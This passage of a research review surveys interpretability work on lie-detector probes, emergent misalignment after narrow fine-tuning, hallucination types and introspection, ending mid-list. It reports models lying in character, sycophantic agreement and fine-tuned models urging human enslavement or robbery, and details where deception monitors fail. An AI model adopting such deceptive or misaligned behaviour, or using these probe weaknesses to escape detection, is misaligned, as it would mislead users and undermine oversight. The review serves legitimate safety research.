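A model playing a flat-earther outputs falsehoods that suit the character. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used such characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* to find out what eight existing probes detect. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant.

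In the easier test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The harder test put both answers after the character's prompt. A further test set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B:

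| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

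The low scores in the last column mean that the older probes mostly rated obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts and added questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicted truth in the training data. The new probe also did much better on the characters, which it had not seen in training.

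This is strong evidence that some failures come from the training data, but other confounds remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for confounds but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe also detects contradictions of the assistant's usual answers, which is not quite the same as detecting deception, because an actor can say false lines without misleading anyone.

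### Knowing the answer and playing a part

Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate what a model knows from how it lies. Their persona direction is the difference between the model's mean activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial of knowledge after each one, and subtracted the mean activations of one set from those of the other. The wording of the reply could not affect the knowledge direction, because it was identical in both sets.

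The clearest comparison uses only replies that read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.73. The knowledge direction scored 0.79. It also did better than random directions in Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. One persona direction exceeded the random range in Mistral, so the contrast between persona and knowledge directions is not complete.

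Persona directions were more useful across the rest of the benchmark. In Llama, the best one, built from a wider set of roles, transferred with a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on a single dataset. In Qwen, it did worse than those probes.

The result for identical replies suggests that a lie detector might work without detecting anything specific to lying. If every reply is a denial, the false ones are those where the model knows the answer. A model could encode what it knows and what it is about to output without having a component that represents the conflict between them. The two groups also contained different questions, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the knowledge direction's success.

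### Several mechanisms or faulty probes

A probe that detects lies in one dataset may fail on another because different lies have different mechanisms. It may also fail because it learned to detect instructions, characters or wording that accompany lies in one dataset but not the other. The role-play and wording results support the second explanation for many existing probes, but they do not show that all lies share a mechanism.

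Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that types of truth and lie can have something in common even when probes fail to transfer between them. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the types together worked well on all of them. However, a pooled direction can combine unrelated signals, as in the earlier example of refusals and replies in French. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because, when they steered a smaller Llama model, the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions strengthened it. The steering test used factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions.

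Evidence about components suggests that these behaviours share more of their mechanism. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that connections between attention heads in Gemma-2-2B had very similar effects in sycophancy, judging false statements and lying on instruction, with correlations above 0.97. When the model agreed with opinions, it used overlapping heads, but they wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. A probe could therefore fail to transfer between behaviours even if they use the same heads.

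Silencing those heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, so they seem to detect a falsehood and help the model avoid agreeing with it. A model needs such a signal both to lie knowingly and to correct a user honestly. The shared part may therefore be only the assessment of truth, not the way the model comes to mislead.

Smith and colleagues add that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a dedicated mechanism. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though it has only a general search for good moves. Strategic deception might likewise result from ordinary planning when giving someone a false belief is useful.

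An experiment to separate these explanations would have to remove the confounds and vary the kind of lie at the same time:

1. Choose several kinds of lie, such as denied knowledge, concealed trades and sycophantic agreement, and confirm from the model's other behaviour that it holds the opposite belief.
2. For each kind, balance the lies and honest replies for instructions, characters, obedience and wording, so that none of these predicts which replies are lies.
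3. Train a probe on some kinds and test it on a kind left out of training.
4. Patch activations from one kind of lie into honest runs of another, in both directions.
5. Repeat the scenarios with a recipient who already knows the truth.

If balanced probes transfer where the older ones failed, the older ones had learned the confounds. If each balanced probe works only on its own kind of lie, and patches between kinds also fail, the category should be split. The last step tests for a mechanism that misleads. If a shared signal makes lies more likely only when the recipient could be fooled, deception has a common cause. If the signal is just as strong when the recipient already knows the truth, it probably encodes falsehood, and we still have to look elsewhere in the model for what turns a known falsehood into an attempt to deceive.

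## Emergent misalignment: one cause or several

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and developers mostly use it to change how a model does one kind of task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, but the model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training a model on bad advice causes it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

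Training on insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice makes models misbehave broadly, but the mechanism may differ in each case. If the mechanism is the same, a developer could find it in one model and monitor for it in others. If it differs, a monitor developed on medical advice could miss a model that misbehaves after training on insecure code.

Most studies measure the effect with the same eight open-ended questions. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much the overall rate of misaligned answers leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and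 sycophancy. They expressed the change in each behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50 to 65 per cent would score 0.3.

Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical rates on the usual questions. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any behaviour was 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the usual questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models with equal rates on the usual questions can therefore behave quite differently. That alone doesn't show that their mechanisms differ, since one mechanism could have different effects after different training.

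### A shared direction or a shared persona

The simplest unifying account attributes emergent misalignment to one direction in activation space. Soligo, Turner and colleagues introduced this account in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one model on different narrow datasets and computed a difference-in-means direction for each copy. The cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Ablating one copy's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Ablating the same direction in two copies trained on other data removed 90 and 78 per cent of their misalignment.

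Those results are good evidence of a shared cause among the datasets tested. But every copy started from the same model, so the agreement doesn't show that unrelated models would develop the same direction.

Wang and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one. Ten latents strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

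They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during its original training. A character who gives bad advice about everything also gives bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character reduces the error on the car examples but also changes the model's answers to other questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument that the model learns the broad solution instead of just the narrow one because the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data with a lower loss.

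Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents for their effect on misalignment, so a strong effect is expected. They also found that the toxic persona latent became more active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code, which is more informative. However, the code models had the most distinctive pattern of active latents and the most distinctive behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Emergent misalignment therefore seems more likely to have several related causes than a single one.

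Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors, which can be extracted without first making a model misaligned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil". The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations when the trait is encouraged and when it is discouraged. Movement along the vector during fine-tuning predicts how strongly the model will acquire the trait. But when Chen and colleagues penalised that movement, the model acquired the trait along other directions. A persona vector may therefore track only one of the ways a model can acquire a trait.

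#### Removing the persona before it forms

Nadaf's own experiment provides stronger causal evidence. The experiment ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. The differences in activation gave a persona subspace of four directions for each of four domains, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

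The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. It may have blocked a mechanism specific to broad misalignment, or left the model unable to represent any badly behaved character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may also produce the behaviour in other ways.

The result also provides little evidence about insecure code. Code was one of the four domains with overlapping subspaces, but the misaligned models in the removal experiment were trained on harmful advice. When Nadaf trained the same model on insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as educational material, the figure was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, although that presentation had removed most of the effect in the original research.

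Other persona accounts propose different causes. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training gives the model a lasting character, which can stay hidden until a prompt activates it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can weaken the model's ability to tell personas apart. Strengthening one persona is a different mechanism from blurring them all, so agreement that personas matter would not establish the cause.

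### Three shared attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for these components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction and patched that copy's attention heads one at a time into the original model. They then ranked the heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction.

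Three of the 368 heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random lists of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average (368 × (5/368)³), so chance is not a plausible explanation. But some heads may rank highly after any fine-tuning, perhaps because they strongly influence the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned copy in the same way would test this.

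To find out whether the heads mattered to behaviour, they reverted each copy's top five heads to the original model's outputs while the copy wrote its answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No change | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

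The answers stayed as coherent as before, so the drop isn't a sign of general damage. The effect was much weaker for medical advice, where reverting the top five heads reduced misalignment by only 10.6 points more than reverting random ones (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 20.2). Over half of the medical copy's misalignment remained, which points to causes outside these heads.

A further test swapped the three shared heads between copies. Haseeb and Tahir measured S, the model's preference for a misaligned reply over an aligned one, and calculated how much of the heads' effect another copy's heads could restore:

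recovery = (S with the other copy's heads − S with reverted heads) / (S with its own heads − S with reverted heads)

A recovery of 1 means the borrowed heads work as well as the copy's own, and 0 means they work no better than the original model's. For the financial copy, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with reverted heads and −0.037 with heads from the medical copy. These averages give a recovery of 0.070/0.120, or 0.58. Haseeb and Tahir instead averaged the ratio over prompts and got 0.59, the lowest of the six swaps. The highest was 1.19, for heads from the sports copy in the medical copy.

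This is direct evidence of a shared mechanism, because activations from one copy had much the same effect in another. But the study is small, with one base model of 3 billion parameters, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. Recovery on individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The study tested the swaps only on prewritten replies, all from the medical copy, so the results don't show that swapping heads would restore misalignment in answers the model writes itself.

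### Where the directions disagree

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general misalignment direction. They compared directions from a wider range of training data, including harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the datasets so that the same content appeared as code. For example, the recorder solos became the return value of a function called preferred_music_style. These are the average cosine similarities across layers:

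| Base model | Datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

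In the Qwen rows, replacing medical advice with musical tastes changed the direction less than rewriting the same medical advice as code. The directions must therefore depend heavily on the format of the training data. Format also affected behaviour, since datasets in code format caused on average about half as much misalignment as the same content in an advice or chat format.

Li and colleagues then tested whether ablating one model's direction would reduce misalignment in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent.

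Noise is unlikely to explain both results. If the medical and code models had the same true direction, the estimate from the code model would have to be almost pure noise to give a similarity of −0.04, and ablating pure noise shouldn't more than triple the misalignment. However, the comparison did not include a random direction, so it doesn't show how unusual such an increase is. The code direction could also mix a misalignment signal with something that helps the medical model answer safely, since two directions with low overall similarity can still share a smaller component.

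### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that the model represents as similar to its training data. They measured the distance from each test prompt to the average training prompt in the original model, before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(h, m)

where h is the prompt's activation and m is the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored the answers to 822 prompts for how harmful or evil they were. Closer prompts got worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The corresponding correlation for the original models was only −0.07, so the pattern arose from the fine-tuning.

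The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in bins of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. Suppose distance explains 5 per cent of that variation and the rest is independent noise. Averaging 20 prompts cuts the noise from 0.95 to 0.0475, and the correlation between bins becomes

√(0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475)) = 0.72

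in size, although the correlation for single prompts is only √0.05, or 0.22. Distance could therefore predict which regions of activation space are risky while being a poor guide to any particular prompt.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, improved predictions for single prompts by using more of the information in the activations. Activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores after it. They also point out that the starting model can't be the whole explanation, because different training data led to different scores on the same questions.

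Li and colleagues use distance to argue against the persona account as well. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the models differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this correlation can't distinguish the two in that model.

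Misbehaviour that falls with distance from the training data is compatible with a shared mechanism. If every harmful dataset strengthened the same persona, but the persona became active only on prompts resembling the training data, misbehaviour would fall with distance in every model, and ablating the persona would still remove it in all of them. The distance results explain where misalignment appears, but the evidence against a single cause is the low cosine similarities and the failed ablation.

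### Response length

Surface features of the training data can also mislead researchers about how lasting these changes are. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not seem to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

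Length therefore explained much of the apparent recovery but not the misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They found no reliable internal sign of when it began. Earlier work had reported that the path of the weight updates turned suddenly as misalignment began, but in the runs by Rao and colleagues, such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

The artefact matters to the dispute about causes because the medical, financial and sports datasets came from language models given similar prompts. Their answers probably share a typical length and tone as well as bad advice, and the shared length and tone could explain some of the similarity between their directions.

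### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The study of attention heads can't settle the dispute, because all three of its datasets contain advice. Soligo and colleagues would expect those models to share a mechanism, since they expect it of every emergently misaligned model. Li and colleagues would expect it too, because their directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. Both accounts predict shared heads, so finding them favours neither, and a test that could decide between the accounts has to include insecure code.

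It also has to separate format from content, since insecure code differs from medical advice in both. Li and colleagues have already built most of the necessary datasets, including insecure code rewritten as advice. A researcher could fine-tune copies of one model on each version, find the important heads in each copy, and swap them in both directions. The accounts then make different predictions about which swaps restore misalignment:

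| Heads swapped between models trained on | One common cause | Cause depends on format | Cause depends on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and insecure code | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Medical advice and insecure code rewritten as advice | Works | Works | Fails |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Works | Fails | Works |

Several controls would make the outcome easier to interpret. Swapping heads between two training runs on the same data would show how well a swap works when the mechanism should be the same. Training on harmless versions of each dataset would show which heads change after any fine-tuning. The datasets should have answers of equal length, and the test should count misaligned answers that the models write themselves, on many more than nine prompts. If a swap fails, the two copies could still perform the same computation in different heads, which swapping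 the whole output of a layer would help to detect.

Finding a suitable model may be the hardest part. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. However, Schreiber and Goldstein trained only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed. Li and colleagues updated all the weights and got misalignment from insecure code in models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, including the Olmo model that they also trained on medical advice. The Olmo model would be a reasonable place to start.

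Until someone runs this experiment, it makes sense to treat misalignment from advice-style data as one causal category and misalignment from insecure code as a provisional second. A developer can reasonably expect a monitor built using a model trained on bad medical advice to work when the same base model is trained on bad financial advice, but should test it separately on a model trained on insecure code.

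## Hallucination: the same error with and without the knowledge

Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers correctly that the Java Trench is part of the Indian Ocean. When the prompt also tells it to keep its replies factual and precise, it answers "Pacific Ocean". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collects many errors of this type. A model that had never learned where the trench is could give the same wrong answer. Researchers call both errors hallucinations, and neither has to be deliberate. But only the second model lacks the fact, so the two errors may need different remedies.

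### Knowledge and certainty

Simhi and colleagues sort errors by whether the model has the correct answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. To test whether a model had the answer, they asked it every question in two trivia datasets six times, once taking the most probable token at each step and five times sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as having the answer if all six replies were right and as lacking it if none was. They set aside the few questions in between. Llama-3.1-8B had 66 per cent of the answers in TriviaQA and lacked 31 per cent, while in Natural Questions it had 31 per cent and lacked 64 per cent.

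They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some demanded truthfulness, some imitated a hesitant user, and some described a weak student who only had to pass a test. The models now got 4 to 14 per cent of the known questions wrong. Prompts written to resemble ordinary requests had nearly the same effect.

Six attempts can't establish what a model knows. If the right answer appears in 10 per cent of samples, the most probable answer will be wrong, and all five samples will miss the right one 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so the study would usually record the fact as missing. A model that is right in 90 per cent of samples will also pass the test for knowledge only 59 per cent of the time, and some of its later errors may just be from the 10 per cent of samples it gets wrong.

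Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and how much sampled answers varied in meaning. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43 per cent of the errors despite knowledge had high certainty. These errors are unlikely to be just noise, because they recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors from two types of prompt overlapped by 26 to 41 per cent, compared with 5 to 14 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size.

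### What differs in the activations

To check their division of errors by whether the model knew the answer, Simhi and colleagues steered each model's activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors models made despite knowing the answer and 5 to 7 per cent of those they made because they didn't know it.

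The difference appeared in all three models and with every type of prompt. It is weaker evidence for two mechanisms than it looks, because the researchers chose known questions that the model normally answers correctly. Almost any disturbance might return the model to its normal answer, and steering with random directions would show how often that happens. The researchers' steering also failed to correct most of the errors that the model made despite knowing the answer.

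Probes trained under one type of prompt to distinguish correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer did almost as well under the other types, although the prompts caused largely different errors. Simhi and colleagues infer that the errors share a mechanism. But the probes read activations at the end of the answer, so they may detect something more general, such as the answer being improbable. Patching activations between prompt types would be a better test of a shared mechanism.

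Certainty mattered more for the choice of remedy. Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain worked well on errors in general, but much less well when the model was certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. Probes lost little accuracy on these errors, and a probe trained on a larger share of them beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 per cent.

### Asking the question another way

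*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

Their own test requires no access to activations. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in other words, with different instructions and sampling settings but no added hints. The result gives the error one of three labels:

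- a semantic illusion, if any version of the question gets the right answer
- expressed uncertainty, if no version does but the model admits doubt at least once
- a confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none admits doubt.

The first name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", though they know it was Noah's ark. About ten paraphrases were enough for the labels to agree well with those from the full set of 30 (kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

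A stable label can still be wrong about whether the model knows the answer. A model that picked one of the five oceans at random each time would have an 89 per cent chance of naming the Indian Ocean at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it did, its error about the Java Trench would count as a semantic illusion, although it knew nothing about the trench. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which versions of the question they try, and that trying more versions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse.

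Whether an error is a confabulation or expressed uncertainty depends even more on the instructions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 per cent of the errors were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. When they also allowed "I don't know", 4 per cent were confabulations and 32 per cent were expressed uncertainty. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, from 62 to 64 per cent. Most confabulations therefore came from questions on which the model would express uncertainty if the instructions allowed it.

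Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a third test of whether a model has a fact. They give it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and see whether it can supply the missing name or date. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but without written reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 per cent. The three tests set very different standards:

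| Study | The model has the fact if | The model lacks the fact if |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | all six answers are right | all six answers are wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | any version of the question gets the right answer | no version does |
| Calderon and colleagues | it usually supplies the fact in the original passage | it usually fails to |

A fact could count as missing under the first test and present under the other two, so a reader has to check which test each study used before comparing how common the two types of error are across studies.

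#### What the detectors detect

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either type of hallucination. With answer-only instructions, the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty gave average hallucination scores of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. When the labels allowed for "I don't know", these seven methods missed half of the remaining confabulations.

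Kim and colleagues count it as a mistake when a detector gives a high score to a question labelled "expressed uncertainty", since admitting doubt isn't hallucination. This is too strict, because a question gets that label if the model admits doubt under any version of it. The detectors scored only the original version, which the model may have answered with a confident error. Many of the questions behind the rise from 2 to 32 per cent must be like this, because the model admitted no doubt about them until an instruction invited it to. A fairer test would label the answer that the detector scores.

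### How a model comes to answer at all

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Do I Know This Entity?* that whether a model recognises the name in a question partly explains why it answers instead of declining when it lacks the fact. Neither knowledge nor certainty explains this behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they found one sparse autoencoder latent that was active on familiar names, such as LeBron James, and another that was active on unfamiliar ones, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown. The same two latents distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names of players, films, songs and cities.

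Steering with the unfamiliar-name latent made the chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the latent's direction from the weights made the model decline far less often. The latent also reduced how much later heads attended to the name, and those heads normally retrieve facts about it. The steering was strong, with a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, so the result is better evidence of what the latent can do than of what it normally does.

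Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025) traced connections between features, which are units similar to sparse autoencoder latents. A group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked the model something, and features for familiar names or known answers switched them off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no such person. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features, it named a sport, apparently at random. For Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and the model answered "Basketball".

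The same mechanism could explain a real hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It had apparently treated the name as familiar without having the fact it needed. The researchers warn that they needed high steering strengths and had found only part of the mechanism. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

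#### Later tests

The default seems to differ between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including many about obscure facts and many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 were about recent events. It attempted every question about obscure older facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. This model therefore seems to answer by default, and a recent date seems more likely than an unfamiliar name to make it decline.

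Kazei found a latent for the phrases that open a refusal but none that marked wrong answers in general. Steering towards refusal made the model open with such a phrase on every question it had answered wrongly, but only about 30 per cent of these replies went on to decline. Forcing the phrase without changing the activations had about the same effect. Steering the other way turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers and almost none into right ones, so refusal was not suppressing facts that the model had.

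Finding a familiarity signal also doesn't guarantee control over hallucination. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that every detector tested could distinguish fake entities from real ones, but intervening on the signal failed. What is asked matters too, not only the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared 15 relations, such as a person's place of birth, and found that the type of relation strongly predicted whether models would invent an answer about an unknown subject. It offers no direct evidence of the cause.

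### Does the mechanism match the types of error?

Familiarity and knowledge are separate, so a mechanism based on familiarity cuts across the types of error:

| | Model has the fact | Model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Usually right, sometimes an error despite knowledge | Error, as with Karpathy |
| Unfamiliar name | May decline a question it could answer | Declines, as with Batkin |

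Recognising the name leads to an answer in every case in the top row. This mechanism helps explain why the model attempts an answer, but not why the answer is wrong when the model has the fact.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap between errors and correct answers. They blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predicted next token changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, because the error then depended on something the model had learned about the subject. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an example, since Obama is strongly linked to Chicago. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

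Probes on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, where users may be least inclined to check. These errors are defined as depending on the name as much as correct answers do, so part of their similarity to correct answers follows from the definition. The poor detection is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

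The associated errors do not correspond to Simhi and colleagues' errors despite knowledge. A model might answer "Chicago" whether or not it could produce "Honolulu" under another prompt. Both divisions are useful, but Simhi and colleagues divide errors by whether the right answer is available to the model, while the other study divides them by where the wrong answer came from.

### When a split is worth making

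Distinguishing two types of error helps people reduce errors if the types respond to different remedies. If retrieving documents corrected half the errors of each type, and asking the model again corrected a tenth of each, knowing an error's type would not change which remedy to use.

By this standard, the paraphrase test is useful. The seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations, far more than any other group. It therefore makes sense to rephrase a question first and use retrieval only if that fails. Yet 15 per cent of the 91 papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested a different wording or setting.

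These figures don't establish two mechanisms, because outside knowledge also corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations. As with any single dissociation, the two kinds of error could differ only in how hard they are to correct. The right answer may be a close second in semantic illusions but far behind in confabulations.

Cheang and colleagues come closer to a double dissociation. They trained Llama to decline questions that had produced one type of error while still answering those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions with unassociated errors and 28 per cent of those with associated errors. After training on associated errors, it declined 33 per cent of questions with associated errors and 23.5 per cent of those with unassociated errors. Both times, the model declined more questions of the type it was trained on,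 although the second difference is small for 200 questions of each type. After the first training run, it also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, about the same rate as for associated errors. This suggests that training a model to decline won't remove associated errors without also losing many correct answers.

Whether written reasoning helps also depends on the type of error. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had learned but could not reliably give directly. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, unless the model can infer it from others. For facts like those they tested, improving recall should therefore help a large model more than adding training data. Associated errors need an outside check, because they are hard to detect from the model's activations or certainty.

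## Introspection and emotion: categories borrowed from human psychology

Words such as "introspection" and "jealousy" imply something about what goes on inside a person. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so a model can produce the outward signs of introspection or jealousy without the inner process the word implies. If a model writes that a question made it uneasy, it may only be continuing the text as a person would. Transcripts are therefore weaker evidence of introspection or emotion than of refusal, because a reply that declines a request is a refusal whatever process produced it.

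Researchers have tried to address this problem in two ways. For introspection, they have mostly tried to rule out simpler explanations of a model's reports. For emotion, some have tested whether a model's activations share the structure that psychologists propose for human emotion.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

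- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase fails this test.
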